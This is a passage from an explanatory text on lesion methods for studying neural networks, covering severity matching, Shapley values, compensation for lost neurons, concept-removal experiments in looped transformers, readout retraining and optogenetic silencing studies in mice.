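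Scaling was the exception. The networks made no errors with coffee until the scaling factor fell below 0.88, or with tea until it fell below 0.49, and below those values their only errors were omitted subtasks. A threshold is plausible, since uniform scaling also produced one in the simple switch. But Guest and colleagues scaled all the weights except the biases, whereas their other kinds of damage affected only the context units and their connections. Scaling the recurrent weights alone would show whether the different effect comes from the kind of damage or from its location.

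### Matching the amount of damage

Cutting 5% of the connections may not be as severe as removing 5% of the units, and noise has no natural expression as a percentage. Comparing kinds of damage at unequal severity can make their effects look different when they are the same. Suppose that cutting and noise act in the same way, and that damage of strength $x$ leaves a share $1/(1+e^{(x-c)/0.05})$ of the items correct, with $c = 0.40$ for animals and $0.50$ for artefacts.

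| Strength of damage | Animals correct | Artefacts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.45 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.65 | 1% | 5% |

An experimenter who happens to cut at a strength of 0.25 and add noise at 0.45 will conclude that cutting causes a slight general loss and noise a selective loss of animals. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter can plot overall accuracy against strength for each kind of damage, find where each curve reaches, say, 50%, and compare animals with artefacts there. In this example, both curves reach 50% at a strength of 0.45, and the apparent difference disappears.

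Plaut and Shallice matched lesions more loosely, averaging over all those that left between 15% and 85% of responses correct. Within that range, the share of unrelated errors still rose with severity, so two lesion sites could differ in their errors simply because one had more severe lesions. Small averaged results across many diffuse lesions in a feedforward vision model, including deletions, weakened weights and added noise. The lesions harmed object recognition more than localisation overall, but an average can't show whether each kind of damage did so.

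Lambon Ralph and colleagues matched severity on a separate task. They chose seven levels of cutting and seven of noise to reproduce individual patients' scores on matching words to pictures, then compared naming. This is a sensible control, but one patient in each group had a perfect score, which many mild levels of damage would match equally well.

Two kinds of damage can produce the same overall error but different failures. In a smaller model of word meaning, Guest and colleagues set the highest level of weight noise to give roughly the same error as cutting every connection. Cutting every connection left only the biases, so the network gave the same answer, a living thing, to every input, whereas its answers varied under the strongest noise. The two kinds of damage differed clearly only at severe levels, beyond about 75% of connections cut.

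### More than one training set

The confidence intervals for the hub-and-spoke model come from 20 networks trained on the same items, so they don't include the effect of choosing different items. Guest and colleagues therefore trained one network on each of 20 item sets generated from the template. The average effect of noise was +0.039, about twice its value for the original template set. The average effect of cutting was −0.012, about two thirds of its original value. The average effect of removing hub units was −0.006 (standard deviation 0.017), which is no longer distinguishable from zero.

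The same kind of damage can also have different effects in networks with different starting weights or layouts. When Hinton and Shallice cut connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, their network still read 75% of food words correctly but at most 34% of the words in any other category. A second network with different starting weights showed no such effect. In one of Plaut and Shallice's networks, cutting 70% of these connections left 78% of animal words correct but only 3% of words for body parts. In a network with a different layout, the same cut left 96% of animal words and 56% of words for body parts correct. Someone who studied only one of these networks might have concluded that it stored foods or body parts separately.

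A selective deficit is better evidence about a network's organisation if it recurs under several kinds of damage of matched severity, and in networks with different starting weights and training items. The tea-and-coffee errors recurred across kinds of damage and starting weights, but Guest and colleagues did not vary the routines. They expect a network trained on many more routines to mostly insert wrong subtasks rather than omit right ones, because more routines could intrude on the intended one.

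## When damage seems to do nothing

A lesion can leave performance unchanged even if the lesioned part normally has a role in the task. Another part may duplicate its function. The rest of the network may also change its activity at once to compensate for the loss, or the network may relearn the task before anyone measures a deficit.

### Units with duplicates

Suppose a network has three units, A, B and C, and succeeds at its task if C and at least one of A and B are intact. Silencing only A or only B does no harm because the other still works, but silencing C makes the network fail. Single lesions therefore give A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 1, just as they would if A and B had nothing to do with the task.

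Silencing A and B together would reveal the duplicate, but in a larger network there are too many combinations to inspect one by one. The Shapley value condenses them into one number per unit. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Start with all $n$ units silent, restore them in some order, and record how much performance rises when unit $i$ comes back. The Shapley value is the average rise over all $n!$ orders:

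$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in order $R$, and $v(S)$ is the performance when only the units in $S$ work. The example has six orders:

| Order of restoration | Unit whose return makes the network succeed |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
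| C, B, A | B |

C therefore has a value of 4/6, or 2/3, and A and B have 1/6 each.

The difference is more striking in the distributed 100-unit switch with feedback of 1.5, which keeps its bit as long as at least 67 units work. If we score only whether the bit survives, lesioning any one unit scores 0, wrongly suggesting that the memory needs none of its units, whereas each unit's Shapley value is 0.01. For the local switch, both methods give 1 to the vital unit and 0 to the other 99.

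### A network that plays Space Invaders

Alon Keinan, Eytan Ruppin and colleagues introduced this use of the Shapley value in 2004, and in 2006 they published a way to estimate it for larger networks. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the Shapley value with single lesions in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm chose the connections and their weights. The network is recurrent because the algorithm could add feedback and gave one neuron an inhibitory connection onto itself. Its average score is 337, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people.

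Silencing either of two input neurons did more harm than silencing any other single neuron, while silencing neuron 0 did almost none. Yet cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other single connection. These results seem contradictory because silencing neuron 0 also removes that connection, along with its ten others.

Neuron 0 is the output for taking no action. Input neuron −4 excites it, and its self-connection keeps its activity low enough for other actions to be selected. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 is selected too often and the player freezes. Cutting the input from neuron −4 as well restores normal play. Neurologists use the term "paradoxical lesion effect" for cases like this, where a second lesion reverses the deficit caused by the first.

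A simplified version with only these two connections shows how the Shapley value works in such a case. Let performance be 0 when the input is intact and the self-connection is missing, and 1 in the other three cases. Restoring the self-connection raises performance by 1 if the input is present and has no effect otherwise, so its value is +1/2. Restoring the input lowers performance by 1 if the self-connection is still missing and has no effect otherwise, so its value is −1/2. Lesioning only the input would not change performance. In the full network, Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a large positive value for the self-connection and a large negative one for the input.

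Neuron 0 had the highest value of any neuron. The mechanism explains this less well, because silencing the whole neuron removes both the harmful input and the self-connection.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The lesions that changed these correlations most also did the most harm to the score, but the size of the change was unrelated to the neurons' Shapley values. The agreement between the two lesion measurements is weak support for the single-lesion ranking, because both come from the same lesions and miss the same contributions.

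### The cost of sampling and the limits of one score

Nineteen neurons can be put in about $10^{17}$ different orders, and 51 connections in about $10^{66}$. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders for each, which gave about 70,000 combinations of lesions. They scored each combination over 16 games, so the analysis took more than a million games for a very small network.

The sampling error of a Shapley value is $s/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of sampled orders and $s$ is the standard deviation of the unit's contribution between orders. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. In the distributed switch, exactly one of the 100 units brings the memory back in each order. After 1,000 orders, a typical unit has done so ten times, give or take three, but some will have done so about three times and others about 18 times. An experimenter could easily mistake this sixfold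 range for a real difference in importance, although the units are identical. Ranked silencing curves, which need far fewer tests, would show no such difference if the ranking came from a separate set of trials.

Even an exact value leaves out how units work together. Suppose that in another three-unit network C earns two thirds of the points by itself, and A and B earn a sixth each, whatever the others do. The Shapley values are again 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, but there are no duplicates, and losing A costs a sixth of the points. To tell the two networks apart, Fakhar and Hilgetag used a measure of interaction from Keinan and colleagues:

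$$I_{AB} = \phi_{(AB)} - \phi_{A \mid B\ \text{silent}} - \phi_{B \mid A\ \text{silent}}$$

The first term treats A and B as a single unit, and the other two give the value of each while the other is silent. In the network with duplicates, all three terms are 1/2, so the interaction is −1/2, which indicates overlap. In the network where the points add up, the interaction is zero. A positive interaction means that two elements contribute more together than separately. In the game-playing network, the strongest positive interaction was between the self-connection and its harmful input. The 51 connections form 1,275 pairs, and each pair needs several Shapley analyses, so Fakhar and Hilgetag reduced the sample to 100 orders. They acknowledge that they chose the cut-off for a notable interaction arbitrarily. This choice affects how many paradoxical effects they found.

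The Shapley value also gives equal weight to every size of lesion. With 100 units, a unit's contribution when 95 others are silent counts as much as its contribution when five are. This is reasonable for dividing credit, but silencing one unit alone is the right test of whether the network can lose it. The units' Shapley values add up to the intact network's performance minus its performance with every unit silent. Fakhar and Hilgetag treat a value of 80 as nearly a quarter of the score of 337, which is correct only if the fully silenced network scores zero.

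### Compensation without learning

Suppose two neurons represent a signal of 300 by the sum of their firing rates, and each fires at 150 Hz. If one dies, the sum falls to 150 unless the other doubles its rate. Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, derived networks that make this correction almost instantly, without changing any weight.

They begin with a cost that the network should keep low:

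$$E = (x-\hat x)^2 + \beta\sum_i r_i^2, \qquad \hat x = \sum_i D_i r_i$$

Here $x$ is the signal, $r_i$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$, $D_i$ is its readout weight and $\hat x$ is the readout's estimate of the signal. The second term of the cost, whose weight is the small number $\beta$, favours sharing the load among many neurons. A spike raises $r_i$ by 1 and $\hat x$ by $D_i$, after which both decay. Barrett and colleagues require a neuron to fire only if the spike lowers $E$. Writing out $E$ with and without the spike and cancelling equal terms gives the condition

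$$D_i(x-\hat x) - \beta r_i > \frac{D_i^2+\beta}{2}$$

The left side serves as the neuron's voltage and the right side as its threshold. How the voltage changes over time determines the connections. A spike in neuron $k$ has to change the voltage of another neuron $i$ by $-D_iD_k$, so two neurons that push the estimate in the same direction inhibit each other. When one of them dies, it stops inhibiting exactly those neurons that can compensate for its loss, and they fire more until the estimate matches the signal again.

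For $N$ identical neurons with readout weights of 1, the cost is lowest when each fires at $x/(N+\beta)$, which gives an estimate of $xN/(N+\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$ and 100 neurons to start with, the effects of losing neurons are as follows:

| Neurons left | Share of signal represented | Share if survivors did not adjust | Survivors' rate relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 1 |
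| 50 | 98% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 25 | 96% | 25% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 91% | 10% | 9.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50.5 |

An experimenter who measured only the output would see almost no change until about nine tenths of the neurons were gone. Recordings from the remaining neurons would reveal the loss immediately. Such recordings also help to distinguish compensation from duplicates that work in parallel, because a duplicate's activity need not change when its partner is silenced.

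In the switch, the surviving units respond in the opposite way. The switch's units excite one another, so silencing some lowers the activity of the rest. Redundancy alone therefore doesn't produce compensation. The network also needs connections that correct the error, which the linear memory described earlier lacks too. Barrett and colleagues note that adding slower recurrent connections to their networks leaves the fast compensation intact.

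### Where compensation fails

In one of Barrett and colleagues' simulations, a network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons still represented its signal after losing three quarters of each group. In another network, with 32 neurons representing two signals at once, the effect depended on which neurons were lost. Both signals remained accurate after a chosen quarter of the neurons were removed. When half were removed, including every neuron with a negative readout weight for the first signal, the network could no longer represent that signal's negative values, though the second signal was largely unaffected. Firing rates cannot fall below zero, so the remaining neurons could not produce those negative values.

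When the neurons died in random order, the same network tolerated losing 70–80% of them. With firing rates limited to 80 Hz, it tolerated losing only 40–50%, because the surviving neurons reached that limit. Compensation by the surviving neurons postpones the failure but makes it more abrupt. Barrett and colleagues call the point of failure the recovery boundary.

A network of four neurons, each covering a different direction of a two-dimensional signal, is already at this boundary before any damage. If one neuron dies, no change in the other three can improve the estimate of the signal, so their activity stays the same. Unchanged activity in the surviving neurons therefore doesn't prove that the lost neuron was unimportant.

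The limit at zero would not apply in the same way to tanh networks, because their units can be negative. Barrett and colleagues point out that in models of this kind, a unit with the opposite readout weight can take over from a lost unit by changing sign. The result for neurons with only positive firing rates is therefore a poor guide to how many units a tanh network can lose.

A network can compensate for lost neurons even when no remaining neuron is a close substitute for any of them. Barrett and colleagues also modelled 288 neurons that represent image patches of 144 pixels. No two neurons had similar readout weights, yet when all those tuned to vertical edges were lost, many of the others changed their firing rates and restored the image. The compensation is spread across several neurons, and each may change only slightly.

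Barrett and colleagues derived the weights of all these networks from the cost function. Training on a task may or may not produce similar connections, and an experimenter has to check by comparing the surviving units' activity just before and just after the lesion.

### Repair in later loops

A network can also compensate for damage over successive steps of processing. A looped transformer passes a text through the same block of layers several times, starting each pass from the state the previous one left. Ouro, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters, runs its 48 layers four times. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) removed concepts from Ouro's state in some or all of the later loops and tested whether it still answered questions correctly.

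To find a direction for a word, they averaged over many texts the matrix $J$ of derivatives of the state at the end of a loop with respect to the current state. If $u$ is the word's vector of output weights, the direction is $d = J^\top u/\lVert J^\top u\rVert$. A small push along $d$ raises the word's score at the end of the loop more than an equal push in any other direction, on this linear approximation. The lesion removes the part of the state that lies along it:

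$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot d)\,d$$

| Removed from Ouro's state | Loops affected | Correct answers that stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the concept in the question | 2, 3 and 4 | 71% |
| Direction of the concept in the question | 2 only | 42 of 42 |
| Ten directions that best reconstruct the state | 2 only | 6 of 42 |

Removing the direction of an unrelated word never changed an answer, and removing ten random word directions left at least 87% of answers correct. Wang and Reid conclude that later loops still have access to the prompt and rebuild a single missing concept from it, but cannot rebuild the wider content.

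The best evidence for rebuilding comes from a related experiment that replaced one concept with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Replacing the concept in loops 2 to 4 changed the answer in 38% of trials, and replacing it in loop 2 alone did so in 21%. When the loop-2 replacement failed, the new answer had typically reached rank 7 among all possible words by the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4 it had fallen to rank 44, and the original answer was back in first place. Replacing the concept only in loop 4 changed the answer in 25% of trials. The failures in the other trials can't come from rebuilding, because no loop follows. The original answer was already in first place when loop 4 began, and the replacement was too weak to displace it.

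This suggests another possible explanation for the 42 unchanged answers. In the replacement trials without intervention, the correct answer was already among the top three by the end of loop 1. If the same is true of the questions in the lesion test, the answer may no longer depend on the concept in loop 2, and later loops would not have to rebuild it. The ten-direction lesion doesn't show whether this explanation is right, because the ten directions may well include the answer's own. Removing only the answer's direction in loop 2 would be a useful comparison.

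In Huginn, another looped model, a lesion can be harmless because the input restores what the lesion removed. Huginn runs a four-layer core a variable number of times, 16 in these tests, and receives an encoding of the prompt again at every pass. Removing ten directions during the last stretch of passes left none of 28 answers correct, but removing them during the stretch before that left 27 correct. When Wang and Reid replaced the encoding with that of a different prompt partway through, the final answer switched too in all 30 cases. The old answer faded within about two passes.

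A lesion confined to one stretch of processing is thus more like a brief disturbance of the network's state than the loss of a unit. The same is true of silencing a unit in an ordinary recurrent network for a few time steps. If the input is still present, the network may compute the missing value again. Silencing the unit throughout the trial would show whether the network can do without it.

### Decisions that slow down before they go wrong

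In *Recurrent Neural Circuits Overcome Partial Inactivation by Compensation and Re-learning*, Bredenberg, Savin and Kiani (2024) trained recurrent networks to make perceptual decisions and then inactivated parts of them. Experimenters often assume that a larger effect on behaviour means the inactivated part is more involved in the task. The simulations show how this assumption can mislead when intact pathways compensate or the network keeps learning. They found that the size of the effect depends on the structure of the network's dynamics, not on the size of the lesion alone.

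According to Bredenberg and colleagues' preprint, inactivation had weaker effects in distributed architectures and was easier to detect in reaction times than in choices. The effects also differed considerably between tasks that the same circuit performed, so finding no deficit on one task is weak evidence that there will be none on another. Inactivating a part that has nothing to do with the task would also have a weak effect, so a weak effect alone doesn't show that the architecture is distributed.

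A standard model of decisions shows why reaction times can be more sensitive. Suppose evidence accumulates at an average rate $v$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per unit of time, until the total reaches $+A$ for the correct choice or $-A$ for the wrong one. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2vA/\sigma^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{A}{v}\tanh\frac{vA}{\sigma^2}$$

Let $vA/\sigma^2 = 2$ in the intact network, and suppose a lesion reduces $v$ by a fifth. Accuracy falls from 98.2% to 96.1%, while mean decision time rises by 20%. With 200 trials before the lesion and 200 after it, the slowing is about 2.6 times its standard error, but the loss of accuracy is about 1.3 times its own. An experimenter who recorded only choices would probably report no effect.

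Bredenberg and colleagues also propose a Functional Integrity Index, which measures how far a perturbation has altered the network's computation and predicts how much behaviour will suffer. The index can show changes in the network that aren't yet visible in its choices.

### Learning during the lesion

When the networks in the preprint could keep learning during inactivation, they recovered quickly, often much faster than they had first learned the task. The linear memory suggests why. With 10 of its 100 units silent, its feedback falls from 1 to 0.9, and the surviving weights only have to grow from 0.0100 to 0.0111 to bring it back to 1. If each training step closes 5% of the remaining gap, raising the feedback to 0.99 takes 45 steps from 0.9, compared with 90 from zero. The damaged network's head start can be much greater than this, because it still has most of the right pattern of weights,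 which training from scratch has to find.

Fast recovery is therefore poor evidence that the silenced units did little, just as a pruned network's success after retraining is poor evidence about the weights it lost. In a simulation, the experimenter can avoid this problem by freezing all weights before the lesion. To study recovery, the experimenter can test the frozen network first and then turn learning back on. Experimenters cannot freeze the weights in an animal's brain, and Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found that monkeys' decision biases faded while part of the parietal cortex was still inactive.

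### Retraining only the readout

Retraining can also serve as a control when a lesion does impair performance. Barrett and colleagues mention that in their two-neuron example, a downstream area could restore the estimate by doubling its weight for the surviving neuron, without any change to the circuit itself. To test for this in a trained network, an experimenter can keep the damaged recurrent weights fixed and retrain only the readout. If performance returns, the units' activity still contains the answer, and at least part of the deficit came from a readout that no longer matched that activity.

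The distributed switch gives both outcomes, depending on how many units are silenced. Suppose the readout averages the states of all 100 units, so that the intact network's output is ±1.29. With 20 units silent, the other 80 rest at ±0.79 and the output falls to ±0.63. Retraining the readout can restore the original output by roughly doubling the readout weights. With 34 units silent, activity decays to zero whichever bit was stored, and after a long enough delay no readout can recover the bit.

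If accuracy stays low after the readout is retrained, a mismatch between the activity and the old readout can't be the whole explanation. But a readout that takes a weighted sum can miss information that is still in the activity. In the three-unit parity code, for example, no weighted sum of the units gives the bit. The experimenter should also check that the same retraining procedure works on an intact network with a scrambled readout, because otherwise the failure may only mean that the training was too short.

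A return to normal accuracy after retraining the readout can also mislead. If the current input contains the answer, the new readout may learn to extract it from units that only pass the input on, even if the lesion has destroyed the recurrent computation. Setting all the recurrent weights to zero and retraining the readout shows how much accuracy is possible this way. Only accuracy above that level is evidence that the recurrent computation survived the lesion.

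## Comparison with silencing in the brain

Neuroscientists can switch off part of an animal's brain while the animal performs a task, which lets them check whether a trained network fails in the same way as the real circuit. One method is optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light. To silence a patch of cortex, they often shine light on its inhibitory neurons, which then suppress their neighbours. The silencing can start and stop within a single trial, so researchers can see whether the circuit recovers afterwards.

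### One hemisphere restores the other

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, silenced premotor cortex in mice that were preparing a movement. Neurons there are selective, meaning their activity depends on which movement is coming. After the researchers silenced a large part of premotor cortex in one hemisphere, activity there quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. After they silenced both hemispheres, selectivity did not recover. The information that restored the silenced side therefore came from the other hemisphere.

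When Li and colleagues cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, each side could still maintain its preparatory activity. This counts against the idea that one hemisphere merely copies the other. In an article from the BRAIN Initiative, Shaul Druckmann, one of the researchers, describes that idea as the simplest explanation. He compares the hemispheres to two roller coasters that run in parallel, joined by a rubber band, so that if one leaves its track, the other pulls it back.

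Earlier network models of such activity did not show this recovery. A single integrator fails because it has no record of where its activity should have been. If its activity ramps up by 1 per second and silencing resets it to zero 0.8 seconds into a 1.7-second delay, it ends the delay at 0.9 instead of 1.7. A single switch also fails, because silencing puts it on the boundary between its two attractors and noise then determines which one it reaches. Janelia's *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* reports that all the earlier models recovered once the researchers had rebuilt them as two connected modules, each able to produce the right dynamics alone.

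### Two networks with the same activity

The distributed switch from earlier sections shows why each module has to be able to work alone. Divide it into two modules with states $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, where $g$ is the feedback within a module and $c$ the connection between them:

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa_1}{dt} = -\kappa_1 + g\tanh\kappa_1 + c\tanh\kappa_2$$

The second module follows the same equation with the subscripts swapped. If $g + c = 1.5$, both modules rest at ±1.29, as the undivided switch does.

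| | $g = 1.2$, $c = 0.3$ | $g = 0.8$, $c = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both modules intact | ±1.29 | ±1.29 |
| Intact module while the other is silent | ±0.79 | decays to 0 |
| Both modules after one-sided silencing ends | back to ±1.29, same sign | sign left to noise |
| Each module with the connection cut | ±0.79 | decays to 0 |

The first network behaves as the mice did. The second loses its memory if the silencing lasts long enough, and with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, half a second is plenty.

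Both networks spread the memory equally over two modules. If the modules receive the same input and there is no noise, the activity of the two networks is identical at every moment. Before any silencing, only noise shows a difference between the networks. If each module receives its own weak noise, the correlation between the two modules' fluctuations is about 0.11 in the first network and 0.23 in the second.

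### Mice whose hemispheres depend on each other

Real mice include both kinds. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both hemispheres at once while mice remembered for 1.7 seconds whether to lick left or right. In many mice, each hemisphere kept its selectivity while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere abolished selectivity in the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left.

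On average, selectivity after one-sided silencing recovered to 2.24 spikes per second by the end of the delay, compared with 2.87 in undisturbed trials. Correct choices fell only from 83.9% to 77.3%. Recovery varied widely between sessions. It was strongest where each hemisphere could hold the memory alone, and it failed in the asymmetric sessions when the researchers silenced the driving hemisphere. As in the two-module example, more independent hemispheres had less correlated activity in undisturbed trials.

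In undisturbed trials, the planned choice could usually be read from either hemisphere. In the asymmetric mice, however, the right hemisphere could not take over when the left was silenced. An analyst who finds the same information in two groups of units therefore still has to silence one group to learn whether the other can replace it.

In a robust pair of modules, the intact module must resist influence from its silenced partner, but the silenced module must later respond to the intact one. Chen and colleagues found that a hemisphere was less influenced by the other when its own selectivity was strong. The first network in the table has this property without any special mechanism. When both modules rest at 1.29, a constant push of 0.01 on one of them moves it by about 0.015 if its partner stays fixed. When both modules are at zero, the same push sends them all the way to an attractor.

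Chen and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on the task, without silencing anything during training. The networks recovered from silencing under three conditions:

- The connections between the two modules started out weaker than those within them.
- Training changed only the connections within modules.
- The units were nonlinear.

Without these conditions, some networks still learned separate attractors for the two choices but did not recover as the mice did, so attractors alone are not enough. The paper concludes that redundant modules "naturally emerge" in networks that learn robust dynamics. This overstates the result, because the experimenters had divided the networks in advance. The robust networks also developed the same state-dependent influence as the mice, which is more impressive because nobody had built it in. How the brain acquires this robustness is still unclear (Wang,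 Abe and colleagues, 2025, *Emergence of robust persistent activity in premotor cortex across learning*).

The asymmetry could come from the input. In the standard task the mice felt the stimulus with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the stimulus on the left whiskers, the right hemisphere tended to drive the left. Networks with a stronger input to one module developed the same kind of asymmetry.

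### Networks fitted to recordings

Researchers can also train a network to reproduce recorded activity, neuron by neuron, instead of training it on a task. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network that fits the activity well also responds to silencing as the recorded circuit would. They first used simulated circuits whose wiring they knew.

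The researchers built two reference circuits, each with 250 spiking neurons in area A and 250 in area B. B sent signals back to A in only one of the circuits, but the neurons' average activity was almost identical in both. In about half of the trials a stimulus activated both areas (a "hit"), and in the rest both stayed quiet. The researchers recorded 2,000 trials from each circuit and used half of them to fit networks of 500 units, one unit per neuron. They trained the networks to match each neuron's average activity and the variation of each area's activity between trials.

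The standard network had smooth units and could connect any unit to any other with either sign. The constrained network differed in four ways:

- Its units emitted all-or-nothing spikes.
- Each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory in all its outgoing connections, a rule known as Dale's law.
- Inhibitory units connected only to units in their own area.
- Training penalised connections between areas, to keep them sparse.

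To silence area B, Sourmpis and colleagues injected current into its inhibitory neurons, as light would in an animal. They scored a trial as a hit if area A became active. Silencing B changed the hit rate by 0 percentage points in the circuit without feedback and by −3 points in the circuit with feedback. In the standard networks, every trial became a hit. The standard networks misjudged the change in hit rate by an average of 48.5 points, and the constrained ones by 7, across both circuits and across tests that either activated or silenced B. For a circuit whose hit rate starts near 50% and hardly changes, the largest possible error is about 50 points.

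The researchers also measured the distance between area A's activity in the network and in the reference circuit. They then removed the constraints one at a time.

| Network | No feedback: undisturbed | No feedback: B disturbed | Feedback: undisturbed | Feedback: B disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Constrained | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Constrained, without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
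| Constrained, with long-range inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Constrained, without sparsity | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Constrained, without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The standard network matched undisturbed activity best but was among the worst at predicting the effects of the disturbance. Dale's law and local inhibition made the most consistent difference. Neither spikes nor sparsity made a significant difference. The value of 1.37 without sparsity has a wide 95% confidence interval (±1.42), so it is weak evidence of a problem.

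These two constraints matter because the light excites inhibitory neurons in B. In the standard network, the units that represent those neurons can have positive weights onto A, so exciting them may activate A directly. Undisturbed trials don't reveal this mistake because other weights compensate for it. The result is good evidence for modelling the cells that a disturbance acts on, but it doesn't show that biological detail helps in general. If the researchers had instead held all of B's units at zero, the signs of the inhibitory units' weights might have mattered less.

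The advantage was smaller with real data. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted networks to the activity of 1,500 neurons from six areas of mouse cortex. The mice had learned to lick after a whisker stimulus and a one-second delay. The fitting excluded trials in which experimenters had silenced one area at a time during the stimulus, the delay or the choice. The standard networks again matched undisturbed activity better, with a distance of 0.62 compared with 0.76 for the constrained networks. Their predictions of how silencing would change the frequency of licking were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for the constrained networks.

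An error of 16 points is still large. The constrained networks predicted the effects of silencing well for three areas (primary whisker sensory cortex and two motor areas near the end of the pathway) but underestimated them for the other three. The model could perform the task without areas that the mouse needed, so lesioning the model alone would have made those areas seem less important than they are.

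Sourmpis and colleagues then used a fitted network to choose targets for much smaller disturbances. If $Y$ is the total jaw movement and $u_i^t$ the input to neuron $i$ at time $t$, a small added current changes the movement by approximately

$$\Delta Y \approx \sum_{i,t} \frac{dY}{du_i^t}\,\Delta u_i^t$$

The derivatives come from the same calculation that trains the network. Stimulating the 20 neurons with the highest derivatives for 100 milliseconds increased the movement, and stimulating the 20 with the lowest reduced it. This test was a simulation, with a fitted network in place of the mouse. In an animal, the method would depend on the fitted network having the right derivatives, and a good match to undisturbed activity doesn't guarantee that.

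Recordings alone can also mislead about which of two brain areas depends on the other. *Hierarchy between forelimb premotor and primary motor cortices* reports that silencing experiments in reaching mice showed the two areas influencing each other unequally, although firing in each predicted firing in the other equally well. In networks fitted to both areas, the areas received similar amounts of input from each other but differed in how much they depended on it.

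### Distractors in fitted networks

A fitted network can also help explain why an animal's memory resists distraction. In *Emergence of cortical network motifs for short-term memory during learning*, Chia, Tan and colleagues (2023) imaged eight cortical regions while mice learned to remember for two seconds which side to lick. As the mice improved, activity in premotor and posterior parietal cortex became more closely coordinated.

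The researchers fitted 21 networks to premotor neurons. Each network had 128 extra units that reproduced input from another region. After the stimulus, the researchers applied a distractor for half a second and counted how often the network switched its choice. Networks with parietal input switched less often than those with input from whisker sensory cortex. Randomly cutting connections between the premotor and parietal units increased switching. Networks fitted to the same premotor neurons also switched more when their parietal input came from a session before the mice had learned the task.

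This suggests that parietal input stabilises the memory. But Chia and colleagues note that the parietal signal also carries information about the choice, which may account for part of the effect, since a unit that keeps receiving the right answer from outside is harder to distract, whatever its own attractors. They also note that direct connections from parietal to premotor cortex seem rare, so the connections they cut in the model probably represent a longer route through other regions.

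Silencing parietal cortex during the delay impaired the trained mice, as the model would predict. After 18 to 50 more training sessions, silencing it no longer impaired them. A behaviour can therefore depend on a region at one stage of training but not at a later one. Artificial networks could change in the same way, so experimenters might lesion earlier saved copies that already perform well, in addition to the final network.

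The same group later studied mice with a genetic modification that produces the protein plaques typical of Alzheimer's disease. In *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease*, Li, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained 11 of these mice and 7 control mice to remember a side for four seconds. The two groups performed about equally well without distraction, but the modified mice made more errors than the controls when the researchers briefly touched both sides of the snout during the delay. Similarly, the difference between the two-module networks showed only when one module was silenced.

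Networks fitted to the two groups of mice, 30 for each, showed a similar difference. A half-second disturbance switched the choice more often in the networks fitted to modified mice, and these networks also had weaker recurrent weights. Cutting connections in the control networks made them switch more often too. Li, Chia and colleagues conclude that reduced connectivity destabilises the memory.

This is plausible, and the mice's neurons did show weaker correlations across the cortex. The cuts are less specific evidence than they seem, because random cuts also weaken a network's total feedback, which explained most of the harm in Senthil and Chaudhuri's networks. Strengthening the remaining connections to compensate would show whether the number of connections matters in itself. The weaker weights are also uncertain evidence about synapses, because the standard networks of Sourmpis and colleagues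 were bad at recovering the causal effects of connections from activity.

### Brief silencing and lasting loss

Brief silencing can make a region look more important than it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting a drug that temporarily silenced a small part of motor cortex severely disrupted the skill. Yet rats with much larger permanent lesions of motor cortex performed it normally when first tested 5 to 10 days later. One rat that received both treatments showed the same difference.

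Zebra finches gave a similar result. Temporarily silencing a region called Nif reduced their songs to something like the babbling of young birds, but birds with permanent Nif lesions sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery. They had not practised in between, so they could not have relearned the song.

To find out what happened in the meantime, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC, a region that receives input from Nif and controls the timing of song. Spontaneous activity in HVC fell sharply immediately after a lesion of Nif on one side. It recovered over the following hours, and the song had returned to its original form by the second day. The recordings come from only four birds, but larger lesions of Nif changed HVC's activity more, as expected if the loss of input caused the change.

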